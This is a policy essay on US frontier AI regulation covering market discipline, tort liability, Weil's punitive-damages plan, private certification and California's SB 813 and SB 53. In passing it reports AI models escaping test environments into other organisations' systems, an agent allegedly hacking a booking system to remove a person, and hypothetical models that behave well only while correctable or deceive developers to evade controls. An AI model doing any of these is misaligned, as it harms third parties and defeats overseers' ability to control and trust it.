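Still, the risk that AI companies will capture their regulator is a good reason to be careful about how much discretion it gets. Companies have a strong incentive to lobby an official who can approve one company's model and delay another's, and much less incentive to lobby over a duty to publish test results.

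### Delay has costs, and China is close behind

Nobody benefits from a useful model during each month it waits for approval. A hospital can't use it to repair weak software, and a chemist can't use it to look for a drug. Delay may also help rivals abroad. In June 2026 Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Ball fears that a single bad court ruling could set the industry back by far more than a month.

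A 30-day test before release would take up between a ninth and a sixth of a lead of six to nine months. But the developer could train its next model during those 30 days, so the delays from successive tests wouldn't add up. A year-long approval process would last longer than the lead itself, and supporters of the market can reasonably say that short official deadlines often become long ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that competition between countries gives a government much reason to tolerate accidents, since the effects of accidents are mostly local. They compare AI with nuclear power, where a backlash over safety severely limited the technology in many countries. A serious AI accident could reduce the United States' lead more than a month of testing would. Sacks was also willing to see American companies slow down voluntarily, which suggests that he objects more to who decides than to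 the lost time.

### Resilience instead of control over models

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience, a society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They observe that a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. Someone who asks for a persuasive email to a company's accountant may be selling software or trying to steal a password. If the model refuses all such requests, honest users lose a useful tool, and if it accepts them, it will sometimes help a thief. An email filter that spots suspicious messages works against fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

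The same reasoning applies to larger dangers. Information about biological weapons is already available, and an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders whether or not the customer has used AI. In computer security, firms pay people who report flaws, and defenders use automated tools to find weaknesses in their own systems.

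The alternative is nonproliferation, which means restricting who can have powerful models. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that this worked to some extent for nuclear weapons because they depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, because the basic techniques are widely known and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. Licensing might therefore delay the spread of powerful models by a few months, and a country that had relied on it alone would be unprepared when they spread. For a longer delay, the government would have to restrict downloadable models and perhaps the publication of research.

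Supporters of the market approach also recall the American government's attempt to control encryption software, which officials feared would help criminals. The government limited exports and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

This plan would be hard to carry out. Schools, hospitals and small utilities would need money and expert help, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the government's record on resilience has been "underwhelming", which they blame on a political system with too many opportunities to block action. Resilience also leaves much of the cost with potential victims and taxpayers. Ball, discussing law enforcement that responds only after AI misuse, calls it "fundamentally unjust" to put the whole burden on taxpayers.

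Their optimism about defenders may also be too general. A software company can use AI to find a flaw and release a fix within days, but a rural hospital may take months to install it. A model that finds flaws quickly helps attackers in the meantime. This problem led Anthropic to withhold Claude Mythos from the public.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts disastrously against its developer's intentions, a "speculative" risk. They expect an unreliable system to fail small tests before anyone trusts it with important decisions. The test-environment escapes that Anthropic has disclosed partly support this view, because Anthropic discovered the problem before a disaster. They also partly undercut it, because the models reached other organisations' systems without anyone having trusted them with that access.

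Resilience is worth building under almost any view of AI, and it is compatible with disclosure rules. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support transparency requirements, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. A review in Jotwell, a journal where legal scholars review one another's work, stresses that their essay opposes only overly aggressive safety laws, such as the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Treating AI as a normal technology can even justify strong regulation. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ali points out that when railroads controlled 90 percent of coal transport, states and Congress regulated their prices.

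### Do customers and investors punish unsafe products?

A company that sells unreliable AI can lose customers, and the most valuable customers may be the most demanding. Ball expects frontier developers to depend heavily on their reputations when they sell to banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the White House gathering in September that "safety is how trust is earned". Investors can also refuse to fund a reckless company, staff can leave it, and insurers can charge it more or decline to cover it.

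The self-driving car industry offers some evidence that the market rewards safety. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies. Waymo introduced its cars cautiously and became the leader in safety. Cruise moved faster, had worse results and shut down. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla, which critics accuse of testing on its customers, faces lawsuits and official scrutiny. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that poor safety helped cause the commercial failures.

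But government power was part of this story. Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence, and the threat of losing one restrained the others. No official has that power over a frontier developer. The market did less to restrain social media companies, and regulators were slow to act against them. A company suffers less in the market if nobody can prove that it caused the harm. People can usually see which company made a car that hit someone, but researchers still argue over how much social media contributes to teenagers' depression.

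Market discipline also works poorly when the people harmed aren't customers. Someone who buys a bad chatbot can switch to another, but the patients of a hospital shut down by an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have been the developer's customers. Narayanan and Kapoor note that companies in industries from steamboats to meatpacking have often competed by neglecting safety, because much of the harm fell on other people.

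Suppose a $100 million safeguard would prevent a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. On average it would save society $1 billion, so it is well worth buying. But the owners of a company worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, however large the disaster. The safeguard saves them only $50 million on average, half of what it costs, so a company that cared only about profit would not buy it.

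Supporters of the market could answer that frontier developers are now worth far more than that. OpenAI was reportedly seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in September, according to Basu. If a disaster would wipe out the whole company, the same safeguard would save its owners $1.4 billion on average. The largest companies do therefore have a lot to lose. But the argument assumes that people can trace the disaster to the company, and that its owners will take a one-in-a-thousand chance seriously when a rival is about to release a better model.

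Investors' behaviour so far is hard to interpret. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but it was meanwhile trying to raise at least $30 billion privately. Anthropic's leaked prospectus included warnings to investors but also set out a path to a value above $2 trillion. Investors may have thought the danger was small, or they may have expected to share in the profits but bear only a tiny part of the harm from a catastrophe.

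### Does existing law already cover AI?

Fraud committed with a chatbot is already illegal, and tort law already applies to AI developers for at least some harms. Sacks argues that these laws make an approval system unnecessary. He agreed with Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, that companies could face civil and even criminal cases if they released unsafe technology, ifeng.com (凤凰网) reported.

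Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on advanced AI, replies that other dangerous products have to pass tests before sale. In *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball debate* (Shapira), he complains that America has "more regulations on sandwiches than superintelligence". His examples include medicines, aircraft and cars. Cars are a poor example, because American manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal standards. But those standards are in place before the cars go on sale, and frontier AI developers have no federal equivalent to meet.

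Ball also sees a gap, because if criminals used an AI agent to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to investigate each one, while the developer might have little obligation to prevent the next 10,000. Yet he doesn't want victims to sue the developer for its customers' crimes. The victim of a telephone swindle can't sue the phone company, and an electricity company can be liable for a fire caused by its power lines but not for what a customer does with the current. Intelligence has even more uses than electricity, so Ball fears a jury could find almost any misuse foreseeable. He also expects lawyers to sue the richest company in the chain, whether or not it was most at fault.

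Sacks and Ball thus disagree about product liability, the law that is supposed to make the market work. Sacks relies on it to discipline developers, while Ball would protect many of them from it if they accepted outside supervision.

### Ball's certified private overseers

Ball's proposal works as follows:

1. A legislature sets up a commission that licenses private bodies to write safety standards. To get a licence, a body must show technical and legal skill and independence from the AI industry.
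2. A developer that wants certification chooses one of these bodies. No developer has to join.
3. The private body checks each year that the developer meets its published standards.
4. While the certificate lasts, victims cannot sue the developer in tort for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
5. The private body can withdraw a developer's certificate. The commission audits the private bodies and can withdraw their licences.

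Suppose a criminal uses a certified company's model to break into a bank. The bank could sue the criminal but not the developer. This protection would not apply if the model escaped from the developer's own computers and attacked the bank, or if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Consumer protection, civil rights and other statutes would still apply.

Ball wants several private bodies to compete because he expects them to find cheaper and better ways of checking AI, including by using AI itself. The danger is that developers will choose the least demanding body. To discourage this, he proposes that if the commission withdraws a body's licence, every developer that body has certified loses protection, which gives careful companies a reason to avoid a lax overseer.

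This is clever, but the penalty may be too severe to use. If one body had certified all the leading developers, the commission could punish that body only by exposing the whole industry to lawsuits, and officials might look for an excuse not to. The penalty also works slowly against tail risks, because a lax overseer could have a clean record for decades. And the developers most in need of supervision could decline to join.

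Ball would let legislators limit the protection for the largest harms, for instance by removing it above $500 million of property damage. This would preserve the threat of lawsuits where it matters most, but would make certification less attractive. No law now requires an outside check, so even an imperfect yearly audit might be an improvement.

### How California's SB 813 changed

State Senator Jerry McNerney turned a version of this idea into a bill, SB 813. Under the March 2025 version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the attorney general would approve private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. Certification would be an affirmative defence in suits over injury or property damage, so a defendant that proved its product was certified would win even if it had been careless, unless its misconduct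 was intentional.

That was much broader than Ball's plan, which covers only misuse by others and makes an exception for recklessness. The committee imagined a company that noticed serious faults in certified self-driving software but put its cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, her family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer. The committee also warned that certifiers competing for business would lower their standards. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself, and Ball was a fellow there when he published his proposal.

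Business groups and lawyers for injured consumers both opposed the bill. McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care, under which a court would assume that a certified developer had been careful, but the victim could offer evidence that it hadn't. The committee approved the bill 10–0, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The bill stalled in May 2025.

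Newsom signed a very different version on 9 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. They may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. No developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit, a developer's audit under a standard identified by the agency is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

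The legislature therefore kept the private auditors but dropped the protection from lawsuits that was meant to attract developers to them. A company may still want an audit to reassure customers or to show a jury, but California will not test whether Ball's trade works. BSA, a software industry group, objected in August that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications for auditors. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to settle its criteria, a year after the signatories of the 2026 accord are due to have hired their auditors.

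## The case for making developers pay for harm

A developer that has to pay for the harm its models cause has a financial reason to prevent it. Supporters of liability want to strengthen that reason, and the Trump administration partly agrees. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that "the best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable", according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

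Bessent and David Sacks think existing law is sufficient. Legal experts are less sure, partly because of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that courts have few precedents on who pays when an agent does damage, or on how careful its developer has to be. Several law professors and members of Congress therefore want to change the law so that developers pay more often or in larger amounts.

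### How liability makes a company careful

In the standard economic theory, which Shavell (2005) describes in *Liability for Accidents*, a company decides how much to spend on care. If it spends *x*, an accident has probability *p*(*x*) and does harm *h*. More care lowers the probability, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The best level of care for society minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm.

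Suppose an accident with a new model would do $1 billion of damage, and the developer has four options:

| Spending on safeguards | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5% | $50 million | $50 million |
| $5 million | 3% | $30 million | $35 million |
| $12 million | 2% | $20 million | $32 million |
| $30 million | 1.5% | $15 million | $45 million |

Spending $12 million is best. Going up to $30 million would cost another $18 million and prevent only $5 million of expected harm. Under strict liability the developer pays for every accident it causes, so it bears the full total in the last column and will choose to spend $12 million without being told which safeguards to buy. A regulator who ordered particular safeguards would need to know most of what is in the table, while a court only has to measure the damage.

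A negligence rule can produce the same spending, but the court must also work out that $12 million was the right amount and find out what the developer did. If it gets both right, a developer that spends $12 million owes nothing after an accident, while one that spends $5 million faces $30 million of expected damages.

Under negligence, though, the remaining $20 million of expected harm falls on the victims. Suppose releasing the model would bring in $25 million before safety costs, and that the model is worth the same amount to society. Under negligence, a careful developer would make $13 million after safety costs and release it. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $7 million and not release it. That is better for society, because the safety costs and expected harm together exceed the model's value. Shavell shows that negligence generally leads to too much of a dangerous activity,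 and that the problem grows with the expected harm.

Real developers don't collect the whole value of their models. A model that helps chemists find a drug may be worth far more to patients than it earns for its developer. A developer that pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit may hold back some models that are worth releasing.

### What is reasonable care when nobody knows?

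In 2024 the research organisation RAND published *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a guide by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey. It covers large-scale harm, whether models cause it on their own or people use them to cause it. If an agent breaks into a bank on its own, the court case will depend on the developer's safeguards. But if a thief directs the agent, the developer will blame the thief, and the bank will have to persuade the court that the developer should have guarded against him.

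In negligence cases, courts consider what other companies in the industry do, but they can demand more. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios and so missed the weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable anyway, because a radio was cheap and would have prevented the loss. By the same reasoning, an AI developer can't excuse itself by showing that its rivals are equally careless.

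The cargo owners in that case could name a radio as the missing precaution. The victim of an AI accident also has to name a precaution that the developer should have taken, but researchers may not know of one that would have worked. She could argue that a careful company wouldn't have released the model at all, but the jury would then have to weigh all the model's benefits against a danger that experts disagree about.

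She also needs evidence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that secrecy about testing and safety measures at many AI companies makes it hard to establish who should be liable. It proposes that developers keep systematic safety records, as companies do in nuclear energy and aviation software. But Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that courts don't always need to understand how a system works. If a self-driving car runs a red light, for example, a court can infer that something was wrong with it. This helps most when everyone knows what the machine should have done, and less when a model does something harmful that nobody had thought to forbid.

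An unclear standard can make companies too careful as well as too careless. Shavell shows that if courts make modest mistakes in judging care, a company will tend to spend more than the ideal amount on care so that it exceeds the standard by a safe margin.

Product liability concerns the product more than the company's conduct. If a car's brakes fail because a worker fitted them badly, the manufacturer pays however well it ran the factory. AI models seldom fail this way, since every copy is the same. The victim would usually have to argue that the design was defective, and in many states she would have to show that the developer could have used a safer one at reasonable cost. That makes the case hard in much the same way as a negligence case. She could instead argue that the developer failed to warn users of a danger. Courts have also not settled whether software counts as a product.

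Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove that the developer was careless or the design defective. American courts reserve it mainly for unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants frontier AI to count as one. His *Your AI Breaks It?* defines these activities as uncommon ones that can create large risks even when the people doing them are careful. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to treat AI this way if they see it as socially useful. He expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. If Calo is right about the courts, strict liability will have to come from legislators. Paul Ohm of Georgetown University urged Congress to adopt it at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, according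 to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

Strict liability also has a weakness when two parties contribute to an accident. In Australia, a man asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The user, the developer and perhaps a company that customised the agent could each have done something to prevent this. If courts always split the damages equally between a developer and a business that uses its model, each pays for only half the harm and has too little reason to prevent it. Shavell explains that negligence avoids this problem if courts set the standard of care correctly, because a company that was careless pays for all the harm when the other was careful.

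### Shavell's four factors

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a working paper that the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 1984, names four things that determine whether liability or regulation is the better way to control a risk:

- whether companies or the government know more about the risk
- whether companies could pay for all the harm they might do
- whether companies might escape a lawsuit
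- how much each system costs to run

Developers know more than officials about their own models, which is an argument for liability. Their advantage shrinks for catastrophes, because no developer has seen one. A government that could compare test results from several companies, or that had secret intelligence about would-be attackers, might know things that no single developer does.

Ability to pay favours regulation, because a company can lose no more than it has.

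A developer might also escape liability because nobody can prove that it caused the harm. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose a terrorist makes a virus with help from three companies' chatbots and some published papers, and each chatbot is 25 percent likely to have supplied the crucial step. Each developer falls below the 50 percent threshold, so none pays. Shavell points out that a company that expects to stay below this threshold has no reason to reduce the risk. Courts have sometimes used proportional liability instead, under which each developer would pay a quarter of the damages.

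Liability is usually cheaper to run than inspection, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors also have to check companies that would never have caused one. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so inspecting them all would cost very little compared with the damage a catastrophe could do.

Most of these factors favour liability for everyday harm, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, and regulation for catastrophes. Shavell concluded that society should directly limit activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. But Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that it is often best to use both liability and regulation when regulators know too little to get the rules right and companies sometimes avoid paying.

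### Weil's plan for disasters too large to pay for

Weil has tried to make liability work for catastrophes as well. Three other researchers, including RAND's Ramakrishnan, had argued that tort law should mostly be a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on others without paying for them.

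Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), the announcement of a talk he gave at Harvard that February, outlines his three-part plan. Developers would be strictly liable for harm. They would have to carry liability insurance, with more coverage required as their models gained dangerous abilities. They would also owe punitive damages to reflect risks that no insurer could cover.

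Courts normally award punitive damages to punish malicious or reckless behaviour. Economists would also use them to correct for the chance that a company escapes liability. If a factory dumps poison at night and gets caught only one time in four, ordinary damages make it pay for only a quarter of the harm it does. Shavell shows that a court can correct this by multiplying the damages by four. In general, if a company does harm *h* and has to pay with probability *q*, the right award is *h*/*q*.

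An AI developer would escape paying for the worst disasters because it would be bankrupt, or because no courts would be left. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, therefore proposes to "pull forward" the expected liability, by adding it to the damages for smaller accidents that a developer can pay for. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

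punitive damages = (chance of the disaster × cost of the disaster) ÷ chance of the payable accident

Suppose an agent could escape from its developer's computers. It has a 1 in 100 chance of shutting down a chain of hospitals and doing $1 billion of damage. An escape also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a disaster costing $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year. The expected loss from the disaster is $10 billion. To make the developer expect to pay that much, a court would have to add $1 trillion in punitive damages to the $1 billion for the hospital damage, since a 1 in 100 chance of paying $1 trillion also has an expected cost of $10 billion.

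The punitive damages would change the developer's decisions. Suppose better containment would cost $2 billion and halve the chance of both events. With ordinary damages alone, it would save the developer an average of $5 million in damages, so a company that cared only about profit wouldn't buy it. With punitive damages added, the average saving would be about $5 billion.

Weil would add punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way of preventing the accident would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. Better containment might meet this condition. But if a chatbot recommended the wrong dose because it used an old list of medicines, the patient would receive ordinary damages, because updating the list would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

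### Would the Supreme Court allow it?

In a summary of his paper, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil identifies two main faults in current law: victims have to prove negligence, and punitive damages are too limited. Some of those limits come from the Constitution, so neither a state nor Congress can override them with an ordinary law.

The insurance company State Farm refused to settle claims against one of its customers, Curtis Campbell, and left him facing a judgment far larger than his policy covered. He sued, and Utah's highest court approved $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. The US Supreme Court overturned the award in *State Farm v. Campbell* in 2003. It set no fixed limit, but it said that few awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. It added that when the compensation is already large,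 the Constitution might allow no more than an equal amount in punitive damages.

In the hospital example, Weil's plan would require punitive damages of 1,000 times the compensation. If they were limited to nine times the compensation, they would be $9 billion. A 1 in 100 chance of paying that has an expected cost of $90 million, less than 1 percent of the $10 billion expected cost that the plan is meant to impose on the developer. If punitive damages were limited to the same amount as the compensation, the expected cost would be $10 million.

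Weil's supporters could argue that courts should count the harm a company risked as well as the harm it did. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld a $10 million punitive award for $19,000 of actual damage, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who aren't part of the lawsuit. Nearly everyone at risk from an AI catastrophe would be outside the hospitals' lawsuit, so the precedents seem to be against Weil, and a trillion-dollar award would probably not survive an appeal.

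Congress could avoid the problem by charging developers for risk directly, for instance with a tax based on the expected loss from each model. This would work even if no accident ever happened. But officials would have to estimate the chance of a disaster, and one attraction of liability is that nobody in government has to do that.

Weil's plan loses much of that attraction too. Under ordinary strict liability, a court only has to measure the harm that occurred. To calculate the punitive damages Weil proposes, it would also have to estimate the probability and cost of a disaster that has never happened. Expert witnesses could easily disagree about whether the chance of the $100 trillion disaster is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, and a jury that accepted the lower figure would award $10 billion instead of $1 trillion.

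### What if there is no warning?

The plan also depends on smaller accidents being reasonably likely. The prospect of paying for one is enough to influence the developer, even if none happens. But some disasters might come with almost no chance of a smaller accident first. A model might behave well while people could still correct it, and misbehave only when they couldn't. If the chance of a smaller accident were one in a million, the award in the hospital example would have to be $10 quadrillion, a hundred times the cost of the disaster. No company could pay even a small fraction of that, so the threat would have little effect.

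Developers could also prevent the small accidents without making a disaster less likely. In the hospital example, the developer might block its agents from reaching hospital networks but do nothing about their tendency to escape. It would avoid the lawsuit, and the public would lose a warning. Weil accepts that this danger is real and calls it a "Goodhart problem", after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it. He proposes making the award depend heavily on how closely the accident is connected to the larger risk, so that developers gain most from fixing what the two have in common. This would help, but it would give the jury another quantity to estimate.

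A mathematical model by Chen and colleagues partly supports Weil's argument. They find that society can be better off when producers of AI-powered products have to pay more than the harm they cause in ordinary accidents. But when developers can do research aimed specifically at extreme risks, liability cannot produce the ideal result, and regulations that limit those risks can do better.

Weil's plan is most convincing for dangers that would probably first cause accidents small enough for a company to pay for. The escapes Anthropic has disclosed suggest that loss of control may partly be such a danger. Strict liability with punitive damages, even within the constitutional limit, would give developers a stronger reason to prevent such escapes, though it would charge them for only a tiny part of the risk of a catastrophe.

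### Bills to widen or limit liability

Without a federal law, judges and state legislators have to decide who pays for AI harm. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) argues that they lack the tools to make the results consistent or fair. Members of Congress have proposed several laws, but Congress had enacted none of them by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed.

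The AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. The grounds would include defective design and failure to warn, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. The bill would largely settle whether AI counts as a product, but victims suing on those grounds would still have to show what was wrong with the design or the warnings. It would override state law only where the two conflict, according to *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, an analysis by the law firm Leake Andersson.

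Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act to close a gap in the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when an AI agent breaks into a computer without anyone telling it to. Stanciuc reports that Weil told Bloomberg an agent might do something that would be a crime if a human did it, without anyone being legally responsible.

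According to a Taiwanese report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would make a developer civilly and criminally liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. The threat of prison would frighten people who might not fear a fine on the company, and it doesn't depend on how much money the company has. But "reasonable safeguards" is a negligence standard, so prosecutors and victims would still have to show what the developer should have done.

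Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would go further. In October 2026 she released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, which is close to the strict liability that Weil and Ohm want.

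Two other drafts would impose a duty of care on AI companies. Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would require developers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The other, which Senate negotiators were working on in September, would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

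A bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, would limit liability instead. It would protect developers, on certain conditions, when licensed professionals use their products, and would stop states from making their own rules on the subject, PYMNTS reports. If a doctor relied on a mistaken AI diagnosis, the patient might be able to sue the doctor but not the developer. This could matter a great deal to patients, but it has little to do with an agent that escapes or a terrorist who builds a weapon. The original version of California's SB 813 would have given developers broader protection, but legislators removed that provision.

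States could also adopt strict liability themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that Max Tegmark co-founded, published a model bill for them in July 2026. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) classes frontier AI development as an "ultra-hazardous activity" when it causes a catastrophe. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), victims would not have to prove a defect, and a developer could not argue in its defense that the model had acted on its own.

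Liability will probably return to Congress in January. Democrats are preparing bills on company liability and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Trump could veto them, but he would have to explain why he opposes a law that makes developers liable for what they build when his own Treasury Secretary says they should be.

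## The case for state regulation and what the state laws require

While Congress debates who should pay for AI accidents, three states have passed laws to help prevent them. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect on 1 January 2027. All three rely mainly on disclosure. The largest developers must explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risk and then do what they said.

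### Why supporters turn to the states

Supporters of state regulation point out that states have acted while Congress has not. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he said that Congress and the President should pass something similar but had "so far been unwilling", the Daily Herald reported. The bill had passed the Illinois House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to MeriTalk, so it also had Republican support. Governor Gavin Newsom had given much the same reason for signing SB 53 in California, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

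A few states can also affect the whole industry. The office of the Governor of California (2025) counts 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies in the state. Illinois lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). A developer is unlikely to train separate models for Illinois and Texas, so precautions it takes to comply with Illinois law will usually protect Texans too. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have created a "de facto national compliance standard", and another firm's paper, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion. But Texas officials can't enforce these laws, and if California's attorney general decides not to sue over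 a broken safety promise, nobody else can collect the penalty.

State attorneys general already enforce consumer protection law against lenders that hide fees and car dealers that wind back odometers, so they have experience checking whether a company told the truth. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, set up a unit in November to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). But judging whether a company properly tested its model for biological weapons skills will take expertise that most consumer lawyers don't have.

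Finally, states can try different rules. Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a laboratory, testing new policies without risk to the rest of the country. This works less well for frontier AI than for school funding, because the same few companies fall under all three laws. A developer that has to report an accident to New York within three days will probably tell California at the same time, so nobody will learn whether California's longer deadline would have been enough. States may learn more from other differences, such as Illinois's requirement for outside audits. If those auditors keep finding broken promises that California officials had missed, other states will have a good reason to require audits.

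### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 puts some duties on every frontier developer and heavier ones on large developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million. GovBuddy's *SB 53* contains the full text.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. A smaller developer's report covers basics such as the model's intended uses, supported languages and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and explain how much outside evaluators were involved.

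Large developers must also publish a frontier AI framework covering ten topics, including how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it uses outside assessors. The framework must also cover the risk from models that the company uses internally. A developer may use its most capable model for its own research months before releasing it to the public. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those internal risks. The public can't see these summaries. Companies may black out trade secrets and security details in the documents they publish, but must keep the originals for five years.

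SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes dangers from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form. If a chatbot repeats a paragraph from a chemistry textbook, for example, its developer isn't responsible under SB 53 for poisonings carried out with that information. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, including the armed forces.

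A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, but only if someone is killed or injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, provided that the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a model broke out of a test environment and copied a hospital's patient records but nobody was hurt, the developer would probably not have to report the escape unless the model had also deceived it in this way. Some of the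 escapes Anthropic has disclosed may fall outside the reporting duty for this reason, though they are the kind of warning a state would want. Ziosi and colleagues conclude in their Carnegie report that California still has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not stop a covered employee from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a breach of the law or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or punish her for doing so. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel for complaints and tell the person who complained each month what they have done in response. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

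But only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents get this protection. Late amendments narrowed the group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An accountant who came across an alarming test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report lawbreaking. If the company had found a serious danger but broken no law, she might have no protection.

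SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and it applies only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that hid a fatal accident would break the law but owe nothing under its penalty clause. The New York and Illinois laws have the same gap.

### How New York and Illinois differ

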